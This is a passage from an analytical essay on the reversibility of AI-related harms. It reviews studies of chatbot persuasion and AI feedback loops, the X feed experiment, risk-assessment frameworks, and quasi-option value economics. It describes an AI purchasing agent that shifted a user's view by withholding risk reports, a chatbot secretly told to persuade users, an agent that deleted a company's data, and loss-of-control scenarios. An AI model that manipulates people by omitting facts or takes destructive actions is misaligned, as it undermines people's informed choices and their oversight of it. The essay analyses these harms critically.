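Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.1. If each user has one unit of confidence, the AI takes a tenth of a unit from each, for a total of 10, and each user takes back a tenth of that total, or 1 unit. This is the threshold, where each round returns exactly as much confidence as the users put in. With weights of 0.11, each round returns 1.21 units for every unit put in, so the recycled confidence keeps growing and eventually outweighs new measurements. Qiu and colleagues prove that the probability of everyone reaching the truth is 1 at or below this threshold and 0 above it. The users' only mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent evidence when it is partly based on what they told it.

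With 100 million users, weights just above one ten-thousandth would meet the condition, which makes it look almost too easy. But people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, and Qiu and colleagues note that a poll of 5 million strangers can sway someone less than a talk with five friends. They leave open how far fact-checking, or AI knowledge that does not come from users, would counteract the loop.

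They then simulated the loop with 100 artificial users played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The users held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which could see all their opinions. On each of four topics, opinions eventually clustered near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, views on whether people will remember the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure to her own ideals were split around the middle at first and close to 0.9 after 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language, but the researchers told the users how much to trust the authority, and the users never received new evidence about the topics.

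The real-world test used WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 people and a website running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users raised, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity from 0 (all concepts identical) to 1 (none related). They focused on concepts about morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, diversity should start to fall faster when the site switches to a model version trained on newer human data.

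Diversity on this main measure turned downward at all three version changes they could test. They report the direction and statistical significance of these turns but show their size only in graphs. In a separate analysis of the heaviest users, each version change was associated with a significant fall of about 0.1, apparently in standard deviations, on two of six measures. The other four estimates were also negative but not significant. Over the whole year, the diversity of these value-laden concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 ones, and the rise is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

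The falls in diversity could have other causes. People may have moved certain kinds of work from one model to the other, or used a new version mainly for a few tasks it was especially good at. The analysis of heavy users compares each person with their own past, which deals with changes in who was using the site but not fully with changes in what they used it for. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred, and call for randomised trials. What people type is also an imperfect measure of what they believe, since someone who examines one moral question from every side would look less diverse than someone who mentions ten in passing. The data therefore offer weak support for a feedback loop, and they cannot show whether diversity would recover if the loop stopped.

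### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on X, formerly Twitter, comes closer to testing recovery. In 2023 users could choose between a chronological feed, which showed the latest posts from accounts they followed, and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, roughly three-quarters had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default. The researchers could therefore compare the effect of switching the algorithm on with that of switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

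| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engagement with X | +0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.111 | +0.035 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | +0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.123 | +0.007 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.124 | +0.017 |

All the effects of switching on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching off were. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

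The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Users who switched to the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and afterwards even their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had not switched. Turning the algorithm off would not change which accounts they follow, much as cancelling the purchasing agent would leave the hospital's records in the agent's format.

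The experiment does not quite show that the algorithm's influence is irreversible, because the researchers did not switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. The two columns describe different people, and those who had chosen the chronological feed may react differently, perhaps because they care more about control. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on characteristics such as age and education and got similar results, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out unmeasured differences. Seven weeks may also be too short for views to drift back. Earlier experiments in which people left Facebook found some political effects, so removing the followed accounts as well might undo more.

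The shift alone does not establish harm. A user could reasonably say that the algorithm introduced them to writers they now like, and could unfollow them all in a few minutes.

### How fast chatbot persuasion fades

Studies of chatbots have measured persistence more directly by following the same people over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with a chatbot for about nine minutes, and researchers contacted them again a month later. In another study, more than 2,300 Americans talked to a chatbot for about six minutes before the 2024 election. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Kamala Harris's supporters moved almost four points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and Trump's supporters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking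 to a pro-Harris one. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, reports how much of the effect remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the longest follow-up, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. Five to ten months later, they again surveyed 2,782 of the people whom the AI systems or humans had tried to persuade.

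| Source | Time since the conversation | Effect at first | Effect later | Share remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | 1 month | Not shown here | Not shown here | 36% to 42% |
| *AI chatbots can persuade voters* | 1 month | About 2 to 4 points | Not shown here | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 14% |
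| Hackenburg and colleagues, humans | 5 to 10 months | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | 5% |

Unlike the human persuaders' remaining effect, the AI's was distinguishable from zero, although its confidence interval runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. In a related experiment, people gave more to charity when persuaded by AI than by canvassers, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

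These figures suggest that persuasion does not fade at a constant rate. If people lost 60% of the effect every month, only about 0.01% would remain after ten months, far less than the 14% that Hackenburg and colleagues found. Most of the change may disappear within weeks while a small part lasts much longer. This is only a rough inference because the studies used different models and topics, but an assessor should still not extrapolate from a single follow-up in either direction.

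Changes in moral views may last longer, though the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on moral judgements was still present after two weeks and numerically larger than at first, but fewer than 50 people took part in the follow-up. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that a shift towards judging acts by duties had partly faded after two weeks, while a shift towards judging them by their consequences had not significantly changed.

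In all these experiments, the researchers arranged a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for an opening. They recruited 3,160 people to use a general-purpose chatbot. For one group, they secretly instructed it to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation moved opinions in another group by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

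This is partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never raised it with four in ten people. But people whose habits gave it more chances to do so were no more persuaded than the rest, and weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up. This is evidence against the idea that many small nudges must add up to a large change.

The experiment is less reassuring about a persistent optimizer. The chatbot followed a fixed instruction and did not learn from its failures, whereas Nadia's agent kept adjusting its summaries according to what she did next. Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. That reaction limits a chatbot's influence when people can easily switch to another, but the hospital network can't easily replace its agent.

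### Telling entrenchment from learning

One could object that preferences change all the time without anyone being wronged. Teachers, friends and novels change what people want, and few people would want back the tastes they had at fifteen. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about tutoring systems and therapy chatbots, whose main value may lie in influencing their users. Learning to read is also nearly irreversible, and people don't generally consider it a harm.

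The reply is right that a lasting change is not a harm in itself. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, conversations with an AI made participants more intellectually humble, meaning more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Two weeks later, the gain had not faded. An assessor who looked only at persistence would rate this change worse than the political persuasion, although it presumably makes people easier to correct.

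A change in belief is learning rather than entrenchment if people can still revise the belief when they meet good reasons to. Holding a correct belief doesn't show that they can. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a chatbot corrected people's false beliefs during conversations, but over four weeks they became less accurate at judging new items without it, so they had, if anything, become more dependent on the chatbot.

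People's own sense of having learned something is an unreliable guide as well. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with people feeling they had learned a lot. People's suspicion that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation with the share of its claims that were false. An assessor who uses preferences endorsed on reflection as the baseline therefore cannot simply ask people whether they are happy with their new views. Those people need access to the information that the system left out or got wrong, from a source it does not control.

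The reply therefore does not excuse what happened to Nadia. Her agent changed her mind by withholding facts she would have thought important, and a human colleague who did the same would also have wronged her. The case would be different if the agent had shown her the risks and she had decided they were not worth 5%.

For a change like hers, restoring the conditions for making up her mind makes more sense than restoring the old preference. The network could send her the missing risk reports, have someone independent of the agent prepare the next ones, and give her time to reconsider. If she still wants only one supplier, there is no changed preference left to reverse. If she settles on 4%, the change was reversible in about a month, but by then the second supplier may have closed the network's account.

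## How existing frameworks treat reversibility

Some published frameworks make reversibility part of severity, so it affects the rating directly. Others treat it as one of several factors for sorting AI systems into classes, give it its own axis or criterion, or leave it out. The hospital network's two harms can be used to compare these approaches. Suppose the network's budget is $500 million, and the refundable overpayment and the price rise it cannot escape each cost it $2 million.

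### Part of severity

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should judge the severity of their impacts on people's rights by "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale is how grave the impact is, and scope is how many people it affects. The UN human rights office interprets irremediable character as any limit on restoring people to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before the impact. This interpretation separates compensation from restoration, although the Principles count financial compensation as a form of remedy.

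When a company cannot address every impact at once, Principle 24 has it start with those that are most severe or that a delayed response would make irremediable. The second condition suits lock-in, which gets harder to undo over time. In its sixth month with the purchasing agent, the hospital network could still have rehired its buyers. Principle 24 would have moved the dependence up the list at that point because waiting would make it harder to remedy, even though an assessor might have ranked it last because it was still easy to remedy. However, the Principles cover only human rights, so they would apply to patients who miss treatment for lack of supplies but probably not to the network's $2 million.

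The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, adapted this approach to AI in its *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), a voluntary guide to assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. HUDERIA defines severity as a combination of scale, scope and reversibility, where reversibility means "the degree of reparability or restoration" possible for those affected. Assessors have to consider how much effort repair or restoration would take, which can differ between groups because vulnerable people often have fewer resources to recover with. HUDERIA does not specify who has to make the effort or by when.

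Scope includes both duration and the number of people affected. An assessor who multiplied the two would give roughly the same scope to 1,000 people harmed for a week and 20 people harmed for a year, even though these harms differ greatly in persistence.

HUDERIA also leaves open how to combine the ratings. The Council of Europe suggests that users consider a calculation, a matrix or a set of rules. For human rights, it says the method might take into account grave effects on a few people and milder effects on many. For democracy and the rule of law, it mentions wide and long-lasting effects. This advice does not mention reversibility, so two teams could agree that the hospital network's harms differ only in reversibility, yet disagree about whether this changes the final rating.

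MIL-STD-882E, the US military safety standard, is more definite, but only about some kinds of harm. Its severity categories include these thresholds:

| Category | Environmental damage | Financial loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Reversible and significant | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to $1 million |
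| Negligible | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Irreversibility raises the rating of significant environmental damage by exactly one category. A tenfold increase in a financial loss could have the same effect. The standard has no category for environmental damage that is irreversible but moderate, such as the loss of a small pond with nothing rare in it. Permanence also affects the rating of injuries, since permanent total disability ranks with death. The standard rates financial losses only by amount, so it would rate both of the hospital network's harms as critical.

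### A factor in classifying a system

Canadian federal departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that assigns each project to one of four impact levels. The levels come from the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, whose 2023 version linked each of them to a typical degree of reversibility:

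| Level | Impact | Typical effects | Special approval needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Little or none | "reversible and brief" | None |
| II | Moderate | "likely reversible and short-term" | None |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high | "irreversible and perpetual" | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

An older text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire had the same emphasis, with impact levels "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The May 2026 text makes reversibility one influence among several. Its levels "also vary based on the duration and reversibility of the decision", and on the system's context and data. A draft revision of the Directive from November 2024, set out in the Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive*, still described Level IV impacts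 as irreversible and perpetual, so the questionnaire's new wording does not show that the government had given up the older scheme.

The change of wording probably made little practical difference, because the points never matched the old description. In the current version, a project can score up to 169 points for risk. At most 52 of these come from questions about impact, which cover rights, health, economic interests and the environment as well as reversibility. A project that got all 52 points and none elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II. In the older version it would have got 42 points out of 126, or 33%, also Level II. Irreversible effects alone therefore could not put a system in Level IV, although no real project would score zero on everything else.

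Mitigation can lower a project's level without making its decisions more reversible. A project with 130 risk points scores 77%, which is Level IV. If it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, for example through consultation and privacy measures, the tool deducts 15% of its risk points, whether or not any of those measures would make a wrong decision easier to undo. The project then has 110.5 points, or 65%, which is Level III.

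Another problem is that departments are instructed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This keeps people from abandoning the questionnaire halfway through, and the department has to complete it again before the system goes into use. But reversibility is often unknown when a project starts, so the first assessment can score an effect as easily reversible when it is not.

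The European Union's AI Act uses reversibility in two places, with very different effects. The Act imposes its strictest duties on a list of high-risk uses of AI. The European Commission can add to this list, and Article 7 gives eleven criteria for it to consider when it does. One criterion is whether the system's outcome is "easily corrigible or reversible", given the technical means available. Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights never counts as easily reversible. Another criterion is how far people depend on the outcome because they cannot reasonably opt out.

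The dependence criterion is close to lock-in, but it concerns people's position at one time, not whether leaving gets harder. The Article does not weight its eleven criteria. The Commission can add uses only within areas the Act already lists, such as education, employment and law enforcement. Buying gloves for hospitals would probably fall outside these areas, no matter how hard the purchasing agent was to replace.

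Reversibility has more force in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which providers of high-risk systems have to report to the authorities. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply it. Whether a harm has to be irreversible depends on its kind:

| Harm | Does it have to be irreversible? |
| --- | --- |
| Death or serious harm to health | No, temporary impairment can count |
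| Disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes |
| Infringement of fundamental rights | No, but it must be significant and on a large scale |
| Serious harm to property | No, but permanence is one factor in whether it is serious |
| Serious harm to the environment | No, but reversibility is one factor in whether it is serious |

For infrastructure, the harm must be "a serious and irreversible disruption". If an AI system's failure cut off a city's power for three days and the grid operator then restored it completely, the disruption would surely be serious, but it would not qualify under this heading. It could qualify under another if someone died. High reversibility therefore excludes a harm from this category, whereas in HUDERIA it makes the harm less severe.

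The Commission softens this by interpreting "irreversible" in terms of time and effort. A disruption can qualify if it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, corrupts essential records that nobody can reliably reconstruct, or disables something like a power substation that would take years to replace. The substation example shows that damage can count as irreversible even if it can eventually be undone.

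Providers must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it, compared with 15 days for most serious incidents. If they do not yet know whether it is irreversible, they should send an initial report anyway. The PocketOS deletion shows why this is sensible, even though car rental bookings are not critical infrastructure. Its data vanished on a Friday and came back on Sunday, so a two-day deadline would have expired at about the time anyone could know whether the loss was permanent. The Commission's approach to uncertainty is the opposite of the Canadian one and seems better suited to irreversible harm, because an unnecessary report does much less damage than a late response.

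A different part of the Act covers developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, who can follow a voluntary code of practice. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, deals with "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Chapter lists three essential characteristics of these risks: they come from high-impact capabilities, significantly affect the EU market and can spread widely through the value chain. It also lists six contributing characteristics. One of these is "difficult or impossible to reverse", which covers both permanent changes and "persistent changes that require extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate".

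Irreversibility therefore counts towards classifying a risk as systemic, but it isn't sufficient on its own. Another contributing characteristic is high velocity, where a risk develops faster than people can respond. A slow build-up of dependence would lack that characteristic, and the list has no corresponding entry for harms that develop too slowly for anyone to notice.

The Chapter's glossary also allows a developer to call a serious incident resolved once it has taken corrective measures "to rectify the harm, if possible" and dealt with the related risks. An incident can therefore count as resolved even when the harm can't be rectified, so someone who counted unresolved incidents to see how much harm remained would miss the irreversible cases.

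OpenAI used a similar idea to choose which dangers to track. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, a category of capability qualified for tracking if its risks were plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm that struck at once could meet the last criterion even if people could later repair it, but a slow harm met it only if nobody could feasibly remedy it. A slow harm that would take ten years and a great deal of money to undo might therefore not have qualified. OpenAI also reserved "severe" for harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, so the framework was not meant to cover dependence within a single company or hospital network.

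### An axis or criterion of its own

In the late 1990s, the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU) made reversibility a separate criterion for evaluating risk. The risk researchers Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn helped develop the council's criteria and later published a version of them. Their version covers the extent of damage, its probability, the uncertainty of the estimates, how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, and how long it takes to appear. It also covers reversibility, meaning whether people can restore the earlier situation, as well as fairness and the potential for public conflict.

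The assessor uses these judgements to match the risk to one of six classes named after figures from Greek myth, rather than to calculate a total score. Each class calls for a different response. Pandora's box covers risks that are widespread, persistent and irreversible, such as long-lived organic pollutants, and calls for precaution, including a search for substitutes. Cassandra covers risks such as climate change, whose consequences are severe and probable but take so long to appear that people do not take them seriously.

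The hospital network's dependence might belong in the Cassandra class, since its main feature is delay, though the damage is tiny by comparison. An assessor who matched it to that class would learn that the network needs to make somebody responsible for the long term, which a matrix score could not convey. But the classes do not determine whether a Pandora risk or a Cassandra risk should come first, which is a drawback for an organisation that has to divide a budget between them.

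For AI, the nearest equivalent is a chart in the Loss of Control Playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) wanted to distinguish degrees of loss of control, from some inconvenience to human extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios of people losing control of AI. Twelve of these had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. The chart plots these twelve on two axes, severity and persistence.

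Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. They define persistence as how difficult it is to interrupt the harm, by stopping either the AI system or the process it has set off. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which does not stand the fallen ones back up. Persistence therefore does not measure reversibility. The PocketOS deletion was over in nine seconds and left nothing to interrupt, so its persistence would be minimal even if Railway had kept no copies and the data had been permanently lost. The supplier's price rise is harder to interrupt, so its persistence would be higher.

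At least, it would if Stix and colleagues had measured persistence directly. They used economic cost as a stand-in for both axes, with the same estimate for each, and converted it to a score with the formula

Score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The number 5.5 × 10¹⁴ is $550 trillion, the cost they assign to human extinction. The hospital network's two harms cost $2 million each, so both would score about 43 for severity and 43 for persistence, even though a technician could stop one of them in an afternoon. Every scenario lies on the diagonal where the two scores are equal, so the chart cannot show a severe but brief event or a mild but unstoppable one.

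They argue in defence that longer blackouts, heatwaves and recessions cost more than shorter ones. This supports a correlation between duration and cost, but cost also depends on how many people an event affects, so a short event can have a high cost if it affects many people. They accept that the two axes are not always equivalent in economic terms, and claim only a rough equivalence for these twelve scenarios. That claim is more plausible than it sounds, because four of the twelve end in human extinction, where both scores have to be at the maximum.

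Requiring a cost estimate also affected which scenarios were included in the chart. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment, in which people gradually lose influence over their own affairs, because it was too uncertain for their method. A separate persistence axis might have been most informative for this scenario.

### Missing or folded into magnitude

The MIT AI Incident Tracker, a project led by Simon Mylius, classifies reported AI incidents and scores how much harm they did in areas such as physical injury and financial loss. It has no separate score for reversibility. Even for past incidents, its scores can miss whether the harm was later reversed, because news reports usually appear within days. A report on PocketOS from the Saturday, for example, would describe the loss of three months of records, although by Monday the harm had turned out to be a weekend's disruption.

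Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) drew partly on Mylius's work when they surveyed 272 AI experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. Level 5, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm of similar importance, such as "Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in". The scale thus treats lock-in as an example of a very large harm and does not separately rate how hard a harm would be to undo.

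A financial loss of $100 billion gets a 5 on the scale whether or not the world recovers it within two years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their examples may not be equally severe, since authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. If so, the scale understates its severity, because there is nothing above 5. The experts also considered only the period from late 2025 to late 2030, so a political system that would become impossible to change in 2040 might not have affected their ratings.

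The experts nevertheless ranked the centralization of power among the five most severe risks, and judged it more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes even with pragmatic mitigations. The ratings can't be used to tell how many experts were thinking of lock-in, such as a regime nobody could remove, and how many were thinking of deaths or economic damage. Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to quantify, and that different experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe.

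US state laws on catastrophic AI risk rely on the magnitude of harm alone. California's SB 53 defines such a risk by the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used 100 people or $1 billion. A court can apply thresholds like these more easily because it can count casualties and add up losses without predicting whether a market will recover. But $900 million of permanent damage would not meet the threshold, even though more than $1 billion of damage that insurers repair within a year would.

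### Does reversibility belong to types or to cases?

Khan and Prithula's taxonomy lists 66 types of harm in eleven categories, which they compare with eleven ethical theories to check that each category matters on more than one moral view. They treat reversibility and duration as attributes that materially change how serious a harm is. An assessor could use such a taxonomy to rank types of harm by irreversibility, with bodily injury near the top, say, and loss of money near the bottom. If some types were always reversible and others never were, a framework could give each type a fixed rating, and assessors would not have to judge reversibility case by case.

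The type of harm does not determine whether it can be reversed. One listed type is the loss of business data. PocketOS recovered its data in two days, but Railway, the hosting company, told another customer that the same kind of deletion was permanent. Both cases had the same type of harm, cause and hosting company. Similarly, "loss of money and assets" would cover both a refundable overcharge and the loss of savings by someone who has to retire next month, and bodily injury includes bruises as well as permanent injuries.

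Ranking types of harm by how reversible they are can still be useful before a system goes into use, when there are no cases to examine. Injuries, for example, are presumably harder to reverse on average than billing errors. The ranking becomes a problem when an organisation keeps relying on these averages after it has learned how its own backups, contracts and staff affect recovery.

The AI Act's rule that harm to health, safety or fundamental rights is never easily reversible is a legally binding rating by type. The rule is factually wrong, because someone whom an algorithm wrongly excludes from a training course may get the place back the next morning. It is easier to defend as a procedure, because it stops developers from using victims' ability to appeal or claim damages as an argument that a system is low-risk. It is also fairly harmless when the Commission is comparing whole classes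 of use and another criterion covers the intensity of the harm. The same rule would work badly in a hospital's risk register, where it would give a sprained wrist and an amputation the same reversibility rating.

A workable compromise might be to start with a rating based on type and let evidence about the case change it. Anyone who wants to lower the rating would have to show that restoration works, for example by restoring a backup or getting a second supplier to fill an order.

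### Who would notice the small steps?

None of these frameworks has a procedure designed for harm that accumulates from small, reversible steps. HUDERIA comes closest, because assessors have to consider whether a system has "cumulative or aggregate impacts" on present and future people, and whether it could contribute to wider harm when others use similar systems. An assessor who asked the hospital network these questions at the end of the first year would have a good chance of discovering that nobody placed orders without the agent any more.

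But these questions are about how many more people a harm might reach, and the assessor then considers reversibility under another heading. In the hospital's case, the same people were affected throughout, but it became harder to help them. An assessor using HUDERIA could fix this by judging the reversibility of the accumulated effect instead of each impact separately, and nothing in the guide prevents that.

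The EU's incident reports would probably not cover the dependence, even if the purchasing agent counted as a high-risk system, because a report requires an incident or malfunction. The European Commission's draft guidance describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended. The agent kept the shelves full at low cost, as the network intended. However, the Commission's examples include unexpected behaviour, so a provider who had not expected the agent to drop the other suppliers might have to consider reporting it.

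The draft's test of causation is another obstacle. An incident causes a harm if the harm, in its concrete form, would not have occurred without it. In the earlier calculation, replacing the agent after 100 integrations cost 595 units, against a budget of 50. Without any one of those integrations, the cost would still have been about 584, so no single integration passes the test, although together they made the agent irreplaceable. The OECD's definition handles this better. As the Commission quotes it, a serious AI incident can be a "series of events", so an investigator could treat the 100 integrations as one cause.

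California's definition has the same weakness to a greater degree, because it requires the damage to come from a single incident. MIL-STD-882E does not exclude gradual harm, but like any risk matrix, it has difficulty with harm that builds up in small steps.

Canada's questionnaire asks how reversible a decision is, but rating lock-in requires asking how hard it would be to withdraw the whole system. Suppose a department automates a benefit and lets anyone appeal within 30 days. Every decision is reversible, but after five years the department may have no staff left who can decide a claim by hand, which would make the system very hard to withdraw. Departments have to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system changes, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews where the system's surroundings change quickly. However, a reviewer who only checked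 whether people could still appeal would miss the loss of staff.

More promisingly, the 2023 version of the Directive required departments to have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case a system at the higher impact levels became unavailable. A department that tested such a plan would have found out whether its staff could still do the work, and roughly how long it would take them. The November 2024 draft revision no longer lists these strategies and plans as a separate requirement.

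## What it is worth to keep a choice open

The frameworks that count irreversibility mostly treat it as part of how bad a harm is. Economists have a different reason to care about it: anyone who makes a choice they cannot undo gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. That chance is worth something even if no harm ever occurs, and under some assumptions economists can calculate how much.

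The idea comes from two 1974 papers, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The standard example is wild land that a planner can develop now, later or never. Development destroys whatever was there, perhaps including a plant that would have proved useful.

### A choice now and news later

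*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the simplest form of the model, which has two periods. In the first, the planner either develops the land, which nobody can reverse, or leaves it undeveloped, which keeps both options open. The planner knows what each choice yields in the first period but not in the second. Between the periods, the planner learns the second-period yields, whether or not the land has been developed.

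Let B₂(1, θ) be the second-period benefit with development and B₂(0, θ) the benefit without it, where θ stands for the unknown facts and E for the expected value. The quasi-option value is

QOV = E[max(B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ))] − max(E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)])

In the first term, the planner picks the better course after seeing the news, while in the second the planner has to pick today, knowing only the averages. The difference is never negative, because a planner who sees the news can always ignore it. It doesn't depend on the planner disliking risk, since both terms are plain averages. The "quasi" distinguishes it from an older notion of option value that does involve attitudes to risk.

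### A pilot or full integration

Suppose another hospital network is deciding how to introduce its first purchasing agent. All figures are in units of $100,000. Connecting the agent to every system yields 10 in the first period and is irreversible. A pilot in one hospital yields 4, and the network can extend it later. In the second period, integration proves either good, with probability 0.6, adding 40, or bad, with probability 0.4, costing 50 because a supplier raises its prices and the network cannot leave.

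| Plan | First period | Good outcome (0.6) | Bad outcome (0.4) | Expected total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Integrate fully now | 10 | +40 | −50 | 10 + 24 − 20 = 14 |
| Pilot, with the later choice fixed today | 4 | +40 | −50 | 4 + 24 − 20 = 8 |
| Pilot, with the later choice made after the news | 4 | +40 | 0 | 4 + 24 + 0 = 28 |

In the second row the network commits to extending the pilot, because extension is worth 4 on average and stopping is worth nothing. The quasi-option value is 28 − 8 = 20, all of which comes from avoiding a 40% chance of losing 50. Full integration, worth 14, ranks above the pilot if the managers ignore the coming news, which makes the pilot worth 8, but below it if they take the news into account, which raises the pilot's value to 28.

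*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) clarified that this quantity is the value of information to someone who has kept the choice open, which can differ from the value of information in the decision as a whole. The network would integrate and expect 14 if no news were coming, but with news coming it runs the pilot and expects 28. It should therefore pay at most 14, not 20, for a study that would reveal the outcome in time. The study is worth nothing to the network once it has integrated.

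Planners often replace uncertain quantities with their averages and so never work out the third row. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe the correction as a shadow tax on the irreversible choice. A tax of 20 lowers integration from 14 to −6, which is 14 below the pilot's 8, the same gap as between 14 and 28. An analyst who has already worked out the third row must not also apply the tax, since that would count the same advantage twice. Fisher and Hanemann agree with a critic, A. Myrick Freeman, that quasi-option value is a product of a well-structured analysis and not an input to it.

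Freeman had also doubted that quasi-option value is always positive. In Fisher and Hanemann's view, he confused it with the net benefit of waiting, which can be negative. If full integration yielded 30 in the first period instead of 10, its total would be 34, and the network should integrate at once, although the quasi-option value would still be 20. Arrow and Fisher had already said that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, which the planner then weighs against its costs as usual. With the original yield of 10, the network should keep the choice open, because waiting gives up 6 today, which is less than the quasi-option value of 20.

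The option value can be small compared with the sums involved. Fisher and Hanemann's 1989 example, partly hypothetical, is a tract of Mexican mountain land where botanists found a wild perennial relative of corn. The expected future benefit is $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it. The option value is $0.328 billion, so development should wait unless it brings at least $0.328 billion more than preservation in the first period. A planner who considered only the expected benefits would develop the land for any first-period gain.

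### Money that a company cannot recover

Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, apply related reasoning to companies, whose investments are often sunk costs. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) reworks one of their examples. A factory costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 200 this year. Next year the price will change permanently to either 300 or 100, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected value of 600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of 773.

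Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the difference, 173. The quasi-option value in the same example is 227, because it is measured against committing today to build next year, a plan worth 545. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) argued that the two measures are equivalent, but later work found that they coincide only in special cases. Anyone quoting an option value should therefore say which alternative it is measured against.

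The example also shows why degrees of reversibility matter. Suppose the company could sell the factory next year for the full 1,600 if the price fell. Building now would then be worth 827, more than waiting. The two plans are worth the same at a resale price of 1,480, so the company should wait only if selling would lose it more than 7.5% of what it paid. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* states more generally that being able to disinvest later usually makes a company more willing to invest now, while being able to expand later makes it less willing.

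The same goes for the hospital network. If it could pay an exit cost of c to escape the bad outcome, full integration would be worth 10 + 24 − 0.4c, which is more than the pilot's 28 when c is below 15. The network should therefore integrate straight away if rehiring its buyers and restoring its records would cost $1 million, but start with the pilot if that would cost $2 million.

### When waiting gains nothing

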